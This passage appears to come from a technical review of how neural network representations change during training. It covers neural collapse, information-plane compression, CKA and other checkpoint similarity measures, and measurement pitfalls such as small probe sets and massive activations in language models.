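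With SGD and cross-entropy, the gradients always sum to zero across classes because the softmax probabilities add up to 1. Weight decay then shrinks the initial sum of the weights across classes. A simplified version of AdamW uses only the sign of each gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount. With ten classes, an update raises one weight by one unit and lowers the other nine by one unit, which changes their sum by −8. Decoupled decay limits how large the sum becomes but doesn't remove it. Coupled decay can eventually reverse the sign of the update, which allows the sum to shrink.

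The proof for sign-based updates assumes that the representations are already in their ideal arrangement and trains only the output layer, so it doesn't show that AdamW prevents classes from becoming compact. In the AdamW run with the lowest NC3, the classes were compact (NC1 of 0.01) and evenly spread (NC2 of 0.14), with both values at least as low as in the corresponding runs with other optimisers. But the classes had not lined up with the output weights, as NC3 was 0.49, compared with 0.17 for Adam. Whether AdamW "prevents neural collapse" therefore depends on whether collapse requires all three properties.

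Researchers also haven't agreed on a cutoff for any single property. Rupa treats a run that stalled at an NC1 of 0.03 as a failure to collapse, whereas Zhao and colleagues treat a value of 0.04 with the Adam optimiser as collapse. Their formulas differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Zhao and colleagues judge each measure against its value at initialisation and its lowest value in any run, which is more informative than a universal cutoff.

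Collapse didn't reliably accompany better performance. When Zhao and colleagues gradually replaced decoupled weight decay with coupled decay, keeping the total constant, the collapse measures improved but validation accuracy hardly changed. Collapse on the training data also may not extend to new data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reports that a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 didn't collapse on test images.

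### Manifold capacity

*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (2024) argues that classes often keep some spread in trained networks, as they do in the visual cortex. The shape of this spread affects how easily a simple classifier can separate the classes, and manifold capacity measures this ease of separation.

Suppose we divide the classes at random into two groups and project all the points onto random directions. With enough directions, a flat boundary can separate the groups. Manifold capacity is roughly the number of classes divided by the number of directions needed. If ten classes need 20 directions, the capacity is 0.5, and if they need 10, it is 1.

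In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) approximate capacity as

(1 + 1/R²) / D,

where R is the typical radius of a class relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and D is the number of dimensions in which the class varies. Both emphasise the points that matter for drawing a boundary, so D isn't the same as effective rank or a nearest-neighbour estimate. If R is 1 and D is 10, the capacity is 0.2. Halving the radius raises it to 0.5, while halving the dimension raises it to 0.4.

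Chou and colleagues tracked these quantities on test images while training VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Accuracy levelled off quickly, but they identified four stages in the geometry:

- **Clustering:** the classes became more compact.
- **Structuring:** the centres and directions of variation of different classes became more aligned.
- **Separating:** this alignment decreased, which moved the classes apart.
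- **Stabilising:** the alignment between class centres decreased further.

The evidence for four separate stages is limited. Chou and colleagues rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1, which makes small and large changes look alike, and they identified the stages from the shapes of the curves. They saw a different sequence in networks with two layers of weights. When training changed the hidden layers a lot, radius and dimension both fell at first, then the radius grew while the dimension kept falling.

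Networks with equal capacity can also differ in geometry. Chou and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process inputs one step at a time, on tasks from neuroscience. The networks reached about the same capacity whatever the rank of their starting weights, but those that started with low-rank weights ended with larger radii and fewer dimensions.

Chou and colleagues took classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted a new output layer to their representations of CIFAR-100, which has 100 different classes. Accuracy on the new classes rose with the amount of change in the hidden layers, then dropped sharply at the highest settings. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not drop in this way. A measure computed only on the training classes could therefore miss the loss of information needed for other classes.

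### The two phases of the information plane

Before the work on neural collapse, researchers argued about whether classifiers compress their inputs during training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked each layer's mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another) with the input and with the correct label. The information plane is a graph with these two amounts as its axes.

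Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a small network on an artificial two-class task, as Geiger (2020) describes in the review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*. Information about the label rose quickly at first, and then information about the input slowly fell. They concluded that training has a fitting phase and a longer compression phase. They attributed the compression to the randomness of SGD and linked it to good generalisation.

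But information about the input usually can't fall in this way. An ordinary network has no internal randomness and almost always gives different inputs different representations, so a representation known precisely enough identifies its input exactly. For N equally likely inputs, the information is therefore log₂ N bits throughout training. If the inputs vary continuously, it is generally infinite.

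Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby obtained smaller values by dividing each unit's range of outputs into 30 bins and treating all outputs in the same bin as equal. Suppose a unit's outputs for eight inputs fall into eight different bins, which gives an estimate of 3 bits. If later in training four outputs lie close to −1 and four close to 1, they occupy only two bins, and the estimate falls to 1 bit. The distances between the outputs have changed, but all eight are still different, so the true information remains 3 bits.

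### Activation functions, bins and clusters

In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018), Saxe and a different group of colleagues tested all three claims and found that none held in general. Compression depended mainly on the activation function, the nonlinear function that turns a unit's input into its output. The original network used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. Training pushed the outputs towards these limits, so the outputs filled fewer bins. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it has no upper limit. Networks that used it generally showed no compression phase.

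Saxe and colleagues also saw compression when they computed each update from the whole training set, so compression didn't require the randomness of SGD. Some linear networks generalised well without compression, while a tanh network compressed and still overfitted badly.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, avoided infinite mutual information by adding noise to the outputs of units during training. The noise makes nearby representations hard to tell apart, so the mutual information is finite and can decrease. They found that mutual information fell when representations from the same class moved closer together. The earlier binned estimates had tracked the same clustering.

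This explanation partly supports the original observation. The tanh networks' geometry did change, though they didn't lose information in the strict sense. The explanation doesn't support the link to generalisation, because Goldfeld and colleagues showed that a network could classify well without such clustering. In their noisy networks, the information could also fall and rise several times, which doesn't fit a single compression phase.

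Other studies found compression in some ReLU networks, especially with weight decay. Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues (2019), in *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy*, estimated information from similarities between pairs of representations in VGG-16, a larger convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, several layers showed compression on training images, but only the output layer did on test images. In a smaller network, training that stopped once validation performance no longer improved tended to end before compression began. They suggest that compression may be connected to overfitting, which is the opposite of the original claim.

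Of the 20 studies Geiger tabulated, five found no compression and nine found it only in some cases. Geiger concludes that compression in the information plane usually reflects geometry, either because the points form clusters or because the whole cloud shrinks relative to the bins or the noise. Graphs made with different estimators can't be compared directly, even if their axes have the same labels. Geiger also finds the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one.

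Networks whose units have only a few possible outputs provide a cleaner test, because their mutual information is finite without added noise. The results conflict here too. Geiger describes one study of binary networks in which fitting and compression happened at the same time. He also describes a study of networks with random binary units in which information about the input only increased.

### A bound on surplus information

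Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, turned the connection with clustering into a mathematical bound. They divide all representations by the length of the longest one, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The surplus information is what the noisy representation reveals about the input beyond what it reveals about the class. They prove that

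surplus information ≤ V / (2σ²),

where V is the average squared distance of the rescaled representations from their class means.

The bound follows from a standard result about noisy signals. In one direction, a signal with variance v can carry at most ½ ln(1 + v/σ²) nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), which is never more than v/(2σ²). Adding these limits over all directions and averaging over the classes gives the bound.

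If σ is 0.1, the surplus is at most 1 nat when V is 0.02 and at most 0.1 nats when V falls to 0.002. If σ is 0.01, these limits rise to 100 and 10 nats. A set of 60,000 equally likely images contains only about 11 nats of information in total, so a limit of 100 would be useless. The bound shows that, at a given noise level, sufficiently strong collapse must remove surplus information, but a smaller fall in V need not.

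Sakamoto and Sato also analysed how long collapse takes under gradient descent with squared error. For a learning rate η and weight decay λ, they prove that the network fits its training data within a time proportional to 1/η, and that the classes collapse within a time proportional to 1/(ηλ). Dividing the weight decay by ten leaves the first limit unchanged but makes the second ten times as long. Both are upper limits, so the classes could collapse sooner. The proof requires a particular kind of architecture and initialisation.

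Their experiments suggest the delay can occur. They trained a network on handwritten digits with unusually large starting weights, which produced grokking. Averaged over five seeds, within-class variance fell when test accuracy rose, long after training accuracy had levelled off. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. Estimates of the surplus information also fell, though slightly later than the variance when weight decay was strong. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information, so only their general trend is informative.

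These networks were trained with AdamW, but the results do not necessarily contradict those of Zhao and colleagues. Sakamoto and Sato tracked within-class variance and the arrangement of the class means, which can both approach their ideal values under AdamW. AdamW seems to disrupt alignment with the output weights, but Sakamoto and Sato did not measure it.

The bound largely settles how to interpret a late compression phase in a noisy representation. Within-class variance is a better quantity to track than mutual information because it is easier to measure and doesn't require choosing bins. Fitting and compression can also be separate phases without SGD's randomness causing the separation.

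Whether collapse improves generalisation remains open. Sakamoto and Sato prove that lower within-class variance lowers an upper bound on test error, but a network can have low error even when the bound is high. Their result concerns variance over all possible inputs, while researchers usually measure collapse on the training set. The theoretical gap between the two shrinks as the number of examples per class grows, but it can be large in networks with large weights. The ResNet18 that collapsed only on its training images shows that the gap matters in practice.

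### Correlation graphs during collapse

Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto's *Topological Neural Collapse* (November 2026) reported a measure that rises while within-class variance falls. They trained networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units on four image datasets, with ten seeds each. For each class, they built a graph with every unit as a node, linking units by the absolute correlation between their outputs across that class's images. They used persistent homology to reduce each graph to a sorted list of the link strengths at which its components separate.

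To measure variability within a class, they split its images randomly into two halves, built a graph from each half and compared the lists. They divided the difference between the lists by the average difference between classes.

| Dataset | NC1, start to end | Variability ratio, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 to 0.004 | 0.01 to 0.72 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.85 to 0.002 | 0.01 to 0.26 |
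| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 to 0.034 | 0.03 to 0.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 to 0.0013 | 0.11 to 0.28 |

The two columns are consistent because correlations measure the pattern of the variation and ignore its size. If every representation moved 99.9% of the way to its class mean, NC1 would fall by a factor of a million but the correlation graph would stay the same. One possible reason for the graph's instability is that most images have collapsed while a few haven't. Those few would determine the correlations, and each half would contain a different few. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto didn't test this, but leaving out the images farthest from their class means would be a simple check.

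The distances between the graphs of different classes also rose late in training, but silent units distort this measurement. A ReLU unit can output zero for every image of one class while responding to images of another. The unit's correlations within the first class are then undefined, and Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto set them to zero. A class with many silent units therefore has many zeros in its list, which moves it away from the other classes even if the remaining units behave the same way.

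Silent units became common late in training. On CIFAR-100, the average share of units silent for a given class rose from 20% at the start to 56% at the end. By the end of training, the distance between two classes' graphs correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 with the difference in their number of silent units.

Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto repeated the analysis using only units that were silent in fewer than 20% of classes. Variability within classes still rose strongly on the three datasets with ten classes. Distances between classes fell during training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and then returned to about their starting values, but on Fashion-MNIST they ended 5.9 times higher. On CIFAR-100, only 161 of the 4,096 units met the criterion.

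They conclude that silent units don't fully explain the late rise in distance. But with ten classes, the corrected set can still include units that are silent in one class, and these add zeros to that class's list. On at least two datasets, the correlation between distance and the difference in silent units remained 0.95 or higher after the correction. Repeating the experiment with an activation function that doesn't produce long runs of exact zeros, such as leaky ReLU, would remove this problem.

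## Measuring how far a representation has moved between checkpoints

Effective rank, intrinsic dimension and persistence diagrams describe the shape of a point cloud, but not which input each point represents. For example, a layer might place pictures of a red bird and a blue bird at 1 and pictures of a red car and a blue car at −1 along a single direction. If at a later checkpoint it places both red objects at 1 and both blue ones at −1, the effective rank is still 1 and the persistence diagram is unchanged, even though the layer now separates colours instead of birds from cars. Detecting this change requires comparing the two checkpoints input by input.

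### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for such comparisons. Its linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

X and Y contain the activations at the two checkpoints, with one row per probe input, one column per unit, and each column's mean subtracted. The bars denote the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score ranges from 0 to 1.

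A more intuitive way to calculate the same number is to make a table for each checkpoint, listing the dot product between the representations of every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables. The two birds have a dot product of 1 at the first checkpoint and −1 at the second. Over all pairs of pictures, the agreements and disagreements between the tables cancel, so CKA is 0.

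Rotating either cloud or multiplying all its activations by a constant doesn't change the score, but stretching a cloud more in some directions than in others does. The next layer could undo such stretching by adjusting its weights, which is a reason to prefer a score that ignores it. However, Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score unaffected by any invertible linear map can't distinguish between representations once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, provided the inputs' representations are linearly independent. With 4,096 units and 1,000 inputs, a linear map can turn almost any arrangement of the points into any other.

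CKA also overstates similarity when there are few inputs relative to the number of dimensions. For two unrelated clouds of n random points in p dimensions, CKA is about p/(p + n). In 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.98 for 100 points, which looks like near-perfect agreement, and 0.29 for 10,000 points. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a corrected version that reduces this bias. No estimator of CKA can be unbiased, according to *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026).

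### SVCCA and the order in which layers settle

An older method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), largely ignores stretching. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) first reduces each cloud to the principal directions that account for 99% of its variance. It then finds the pair of directions, one in each cloud, along which the inputs' positions correlate most strongly, then a second pair, and so on. The score is the average correlation, so each pair counts equally, however little variance it has, whereas CKA gives far more weight to the directions with the most variance.

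Raghu and colleagues trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and compared every layer during training with the finished network. Except for the very top layers, layers nearer the input generally reached their final representations first. They therefore proposed freezing the lower layers partway through training, which saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

Comparing checkpoints only with the final state can still miss a lot, because two checkpoints equally far from it may be very different from each other.

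### Phases as blocks

A checkpoint similarity matrix gives the score for every pair of checkpoints. The values below are invented.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| D | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Checkpoints A and B form one block and C and D another, so the representation changed abruptly between B and C. Steady change would produce a band along the diagonal that fades with distance from it. This interpretation is valid only if the checkpoints are evenly spaced, because steady change also produces blocks if a long gap separates B from C.

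Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, made such matrices for image classifiers over 4,000 epochs. They looked for three phases, in which a network first learns general features, then memorises mislabelled or unusual examples, and finally keeps changing after fitting all its training data. Blocks matched these phases in only some layers. The blocks were clearer in a vision transformer than in ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and clearer with stochastic gradient descent than with Adam.

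The main experiments used a constant learning rate, so a learning-rate schedule can't have produced the blocks. The match with the phases is less certain, because Sharon and Dar placed the first boundary by hand, partly by looking at the matrices. They set the second boundary independently, at the epoch when training error fell below 0.001.

A matrix can also show a representation returning to an earlier state, which comparisons of neighbouring checkpoints alone would not show. Late in training with Adam, the first layer of ResNet-18 was more similar to its random starting state than to its state at the epochs with the best test accuracy.

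### Three transitions in language models

*Triple Phase Transitions* (Nakagi, Tada et al., 2025) combines a similarity matrix with measures of dimension, task accuracy and resemblance to brain activity. It uses 18 to 28 checkpoints from each of several language models with about 7 billion parameters, including OLMo-2 and the bilingual Japanese–English LLM-jp.

The brain data came from six people who watched 8.3 hours of films and television drama in a scanner. Nakagi and colleagues gave each checkpoint written descriptions of the scenes and recorded its activations. They fitted a linear model to predict activity at each point in the brain from those activations, and tested it on scenes not used for fitting. They describe three transitions.

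| Training tokens | Task accuracy | Accuracy of brain predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 billion | Rises suddenly | Rises suddenly |
| 10–300 billion | Stagnates | Falls |
| Over 300 billion | Rises sharply | Rises slightly |

They attribute the first rise in task accuracy to the models starting to follow instructions. This is plausible because they counted only exact matches, so a model that learned only to reply with one of the four permitted letters would go from about 0% to 25% accuracy.

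In OLMo-2, activations at different checkpoints correlated strongly within each phase and much less across the transitions between phases. Intrinsic dimension, estimated with Gride, rose and fell with the accuracy of the brain predictions in the first two phases but not in the third. The agreement may be partly mechanical, since more varied activations give a linear model more information to predict from. Between the second and third phases, the activations changed considerably while the accuracy of the brain predictions changed little, so the pairwise comparison revealed a change that this single number per checkpoint did not.

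These correlations compare activations unit by unit, so unlike CKA, they fall even if the cloud of activations only rotates. Nakagi and colleagues focused on one late layer per model, chosen because it changed most between checkpoints, though neighbouring layers gave similar results. In OLMo-2, whose last checkpoint came after 3.9 trillion tokens, the third phase takes up more than 90% of training and the first less than 1%.

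### Which features appeared and which vanished

A block boundary shows when a representation changed but not what changed. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used similarity matrices to choose checkpoints and then looked for individual features that differed between them. They studied three language models of about 1 billion parameters each, using tests of whether a model prefers the verb form that agrees with the subject of the sentence.

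In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, and middle-layer activations changed a lot over the same period, as measured by cosine similarity. In OLMo-1B, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing until 3 trillion.

For each group of two or three checkpoints, Bayazit and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a small network that reconstructs the activations of all the checkpoints from one shared list of features, only a few of which are active for any given token. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features. They then estimated how much setting a feature to zero would weaken the model's preference for the right verb form at each checkpoint. A feature's relative indirect effect at a checkpoint is that checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect across the group, ignoring signs.

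In Pythia-1B, a feature that responded to the word part "-ists" lost importance during training, with shares of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Features for particular word parts generally gave way to features for grammatical categories, and this continued after accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, some early features for single languages gave way to features shared by several languages, though less so for Hindi and Arabic.

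Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their feature labels are partly subjective and that their gradient-based estimates don't guarantee causal effects. Their method also ignores the signs of these estimates, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at the next gets shares of 0.5 and 0.5, as if its role had stayed the same. A useful control would be to train a crosscoder on two checkpoints from the same block. If just as many features appeared and vanished between them, the drop in similarity would not be a good guide to where features change.

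### Similarity between layers

In *TGO-II*, Kapil and Upla (2026) also report CKA and SVCCA throughout training, but they compare layers with one another at each epoch. In their small vision transformer, the average similarity between layers fell quickly and then levelled off, while the TwoNN dimension rose and levelled off. They conclude that the layers became more specialised.

Comparing layers with one another doesn't show how far any of them moved between epochs, because their similarity would stay constant if they all changed in the same way. Something like this happens in large image classifiers, where groups of neighbouring layers often have very similar representations. Nguyen and Raghu (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, found that these groups form early in training, while the representations inside them keep changing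 substantially.

### The length of the path

Adding the distances between successive checkpoints gives the length of the path a representation takes. But 1 − CKA is not a proper distance. If two successive steps in the same direction each have a CKA of 0.99, the CKA from start to finish is 0.96. The value of 1 − CKA is then 0.04 for the whole move, but only 0.02 for the two steps added together.

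*Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the angle whose cosine is CKA. Unlike CKA, this angle behaves like a distance. A CKA of 0.99 corresponds to about 8°, and eleven such steps in one direction add up to almost 90°, where CKA is close to zero. A representation can therefore change completely even when every pair of neighbouring checkpoints looks nearly identical.

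Krishnagopal uses a different distance to calculate tortuosity, the ratio of path length to straight-line distance. Dividing each checkpoint's covariance matrix by the total variance gives a matrix ρ. The Bures distance between two such matrices is

d(ρ, σ) = √(2 − 2F), where F = Tr √(√ρ σ √ρ).

If both matrices have the same principal directions, F is the sum of √(p_i q_i), where p_i and q_i are the shares of variance along direction i at the two checkpoints. Moving all the variance from one direction to another gives the maximum distance, 1.41, and moving half of it gives 0.77.

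The covariance matrix describes how the units vary, but not which inputs they separate. If one unit first separates birds from cars and later separates red from blue, the Bures distance is zero, indicating no change, but CKA is also zero, its lowest possible similarity score. Rotating one of the clouds usually changes the Bures distance but not CKA. Krishnagopal's paths therefore track which combinations of units carry the variance.

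Krishnagopal used them to test whether more complicated tasks produce less direct paths. Small networks received ten random numbers and were trained to classify whether the number of positive values among the first k was odd or even. The table gives the average tortuosity over ten seeds.

| k | On reaching 75% accuracy | After 300 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 1.87 | 3.15 |
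| 4 | 4.18 | 5.14 |

The last column is a check that longer training doesn't explain the trend, since the networks needed about 2 epochs to reach 75% accuracy when k was 1 and about 175 when k was 4. Krishnagopal also found that tortuosity rose with complexity in convolutional networks that had to combine information from up to three photographs, and after replacing the Bures distance with one derived from CKA. The path doesn't have to be so winding, however. In another experiment, an optimiser that penalised movement of the representation reached about the same accuracy as Adam with an average tortuosity of 1.90 instead of 2.66.

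Krishnagopal found that tortuosity predicts later drift, possibly because some networks were still moving quickly when the measured path ended. This would both lengthen the path and increase the drift afterwards. Comparing the drift with the distance covered in the last few epochs of the path would test this explanation.

### A few directions can determine CKA

Linear CKA depends on squared eigenvalues, so the largest ones dominate it. Deleting the leading principal direction and comparing the result with the original gives

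CKA = √(Σ_{i≥2} λ_i² / Σ_{i≥1} λ_i²).

In the lopsided cloud from earlier, where one of twenty directions holds 90% of the variance, deleting that direction reduces CKA to 0.03. Keeping it and replacing the other nineteen with unrelated patterns of the same size gives a CKA of 0.999. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports that removing the leading component from artificial representations reduced CKA from 1.0 to 0.27. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in chat versions of LLaMA 2, the pattern of CKA between neighbouring layers closely followed the top three principal components.

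This matters because the leading directions may not be the useful ones. When Li and colleagues removed the top ten directions from language models' representations, accuracy on science questions hardly changed. CKA could therefore stay close to 1 even if the directions needed for those questions changed completely, or fall sharply even if those directions stayed the same.

A few unusual inputs can also dominate the measurement. Nguyen and Raghu traced the groups of similar layers in their classifiers to a small set of images that shared simple visual properties. In language models, massive activations (token representations with far larger norms than the rest) can have the same effect.

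Unrelated variation can also hide structure that two checkpoints share. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that if two representations are identical except for strong noise in many dimensions of one of them, their CKA is at most about √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions in the shared structure and P is the number of inputs. For two dimensions and 800 inputs, this limit is 0.05. If a network only lost such variation during training, its representation would therefore appear to have changed.

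### A changed representation with the same output

CKA between two checkpoints can be low even when the network computes the same function. If 100 directions have equal variance, and training greatly stretches one of them while the next layer's weights on that direction shrink to compensate, the output stays exactly the same but CKA with the earlier checkpoint falls towards 0.1. Ordinary training may rarely do anything so extreme, but the example shows that a block boundary alone isn't evidence of a new ability. Conversely, in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, accuracy kept rising long after the visible layout of the cities had settled.

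Sharon and Dar therefore also compared epochs using linear classifiers. They trained one on each layer's representations at each selected epoch, then measured how often the classifiers from two epochs agreed on 1.25 million points in the space of possible images. For the first layer of ResNet-18, CKA stayed high throughout training, while agreement between the classifiers varied much more. The layer's return towards its random starting state was also temporary by this measure. Training the classifiers takes more computation and introduces some randomness, but the comparison shows whether a change in the representation affects the task.

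## Changes in the measure that are not changes in what is learned

A constant measurement error has little effect on comparisons between checkpoints because it shifts the whole trajectory by the same amount. But several common errors grow or shrink as the network trains, so they can create, flatten or move a peak in the trajectory. A single measurement of the finished network would not reveal these errors.

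### Too few points

The participation ratio comes out too low when the probe set is small. The reason is easiest to see if the ratio is written with dot products between representations instead of eigenvalues. For N centred representations x_i, it equals

(Σ_i |x_i|²)² / Σ_ij (x_i · x_j)²,

where the second sum covers all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself.

Suppose the cloud has a variance of 1 along each of d directions, so the true participation ratio is d. Each squared length is about d, which makes the numerator about N²d². In the denominator, the N pairings of an input with itself contribute about d² each. The roughly N² pairs of different inputs contribute only about d each, because their dot products differ from zero only by chance. The measured value is therefore about

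N²d² / (Nd² + N²d) = dN / (d + N).

| True dimension | Measured with 250 inputs | With 1,000 inputs | With 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42 | 48 | 50 |
| 200 | 111 | 167 | 196 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 500 | 909 |

If the true dimension rose from 50 to 1,000 during training and then fell back, the dimension measured from 1,000 probe inputs would rise from 48 to only 500. Using the same inputs at every checkpoint reduces random variation but doesn't remove this downward bias, which is largest at the peak.

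*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general formula. It has an extra term for the number of units recorded, which matters in brain recordings but not in a network layer where every unit is available. When representations differ in length, the formula replaces N with a smaller effective number, N·⟨|x|²⟩² / ⟨|x|⁴⟩, where the angle brackets denote averages over inputs.

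Changes in length alone can therefore change the measured dimension. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and the true dimension is 200. If the squared lengths of 100 representations grow to ten times those of the rest, the effective number of inputs falls to about 330 and the measured dimension falls from 167 to 125.

The correction is to leave out the pairings of an input with itself, which makes the denominator about N²d and the ratio d. Chun and colleagues leave these pairings out of both the numerator and the denominator, and add terms to account for subtracting the mean. A small bias remains because they divide one estimate by another.

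The corrected participation ratio was tested on the last layer of Llama 3, using the final tokens of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. As the number of sentences was reduced, the ordinary participation ratio fell, while the corrected ratio stayed nearly constant. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary ratio was far too low, though it still showed roughly how dimension varied across layers. The true dimension of these representations is unknown, so this test shows consistency more than accuracy. On artificial data with a true dimension of 50, the corrected ratio recovered the right value.

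Researchers can expose the bias in a trajectory by recomputing it with half the inputs. Going from 1,000 inputs to 500 lowers the measured value only from 48 to 45 if the true dimension is 50, but from 500 to 333 if the true dimension is 1,000. So if a peak shrinks much more than the rest of the curve, the probe set is too small. This test is also useful for effective rank, which the correction doesn't cover. The formula above doesn't describe the sampling errors of nearest-neighbour estimators.

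### One token that dominates the spectrum

A single massive activation can make a whole layer look collapsed. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved this for a matrix whose rows are the token representations of one prompt. The largest squared singular value, σ₁², is the greatest total squared length that the rows have along any single direction. Along the massive token's own direction, this total includes the token's whole squared length, M. Hence

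σ₁² ≥ M + αR,

where R is the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths and α is the share of R that lies along the massive token's direction.

For example, suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. The effective rank, computed from squared singular values, is 100. If only the first token grows, to length 100, one direction holds 99% of the sum of squared singular values and the effective rank drops to about 1.1. Subtracting the mean hardly helps, because it removes only a hundredth of the first token's length.

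Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues looked for this effect in Pythia models with 410 million, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters, and also tracked attention sinks. In a language model's attention layers, each token takes in information from itself and earlier tokens, with weights that add up to 1. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much of this weight despite carrying little content. Massive activations, attention sinks and low spectral entropy (this entropy is the logarithm of effective rank) all appeared by around step 1,000 and then persisted.

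The timing is less precise than it sounds. The measurements used one prompt, a maths problem about ducks, and no checkpoint between steps 1 and 1,000, so the three changes could have started hundreds of steps apart. Measuring Pythia's released checkpoints between those steps would narrow down the timing.

An intervention in Llama 3 8B gives stronger evidence that massive activations cause the low entropy. It removed what the first layer's feed-forward block (the part that processes each token separately) added to the first token. That token's length then stayed within twice that of the others. Entropy in the middle layers stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared.

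This collapse may not be the one that Li and colleagues found at the start of training, because they used only the final token of each sequence, which left out any massive first token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that full stops and line breaks sometimes trigger massive activations too, so a few sequences ending in such a token could still dominate the cloud. But Song and colleagues left out tokens with unusually large norms and still saw an early fall and rise in Pythia-1.4B, so massive activations probably don't explain all of the early change.

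The choice of layer also affects the measure. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced massive activations to one layer in each model they examined. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector has an ordinary length until layer 7. There, a normalisation step amplifies it more than the other tokens' vectors, and the feed-forward block then makes it enormously longer. Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, carry it through the later layers almost unchanged.

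This account does not fit every model. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that massive activations in Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B developed in several stages. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) reports that the layer where they first appear also varies between seeds. Two runs could therefore have very different effective ranks at layer 6 only because the massive activation appears one layer later in one of them.

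### Which tokens to leave out

Leaving out the first token solves the problem only in some models. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how much of the variance in a middle layer lies along the first principal direction.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
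| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Even for Llama, leaving out the first token worked only with a software setting that adds a special marker to the start of each text. Without the marker, the share was still 91%.

Filtering by length is more general. In layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, leaving out the 0.8% of tokens whose norms were more than five times the median reduced the share from 99.7% to 2.9%. But the cutoff can matter. In layer 30, a cutoff of five times the median reduced the share from 75% to 8%, while a cutoff of twenty times the median removed no tokens.

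A cutoff in absolute units is risky during training, because the largest activations may grow. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) found a 1.34-fold increase across the training stages of one model, Ling-mini. Ratios can mislead too. In a small model that McClendon and colleagues trained, the ratio of the largest to the median activation kept rising after the largest had begun to shrink, because the median was falling faster. It is therefore better to plot the largest and median activations alongside effective rank, and to compute effective rank with and without the longest token vectors.

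This distortion develops during training. Delisle and Tan found that the first direction accounted for only 4–5% of the variance at every layer in randomly initialised copies of Pythia-160M, compared with about 93% in several middle layers of the trained model. An analyst who pooled all tokens would see a large compression, even if the representations of ordinary words had become more varied.

The dominant direction is still useful to the network. When Delisle and Tan removed variation along it from Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61. But when they replaced each token's value along it with the average for that position in the text, the loss returned to 2.60. In this model, the direction seems to carry almost nothing that depends on the particular text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, the loss was still much higher than normal after the same replacement.

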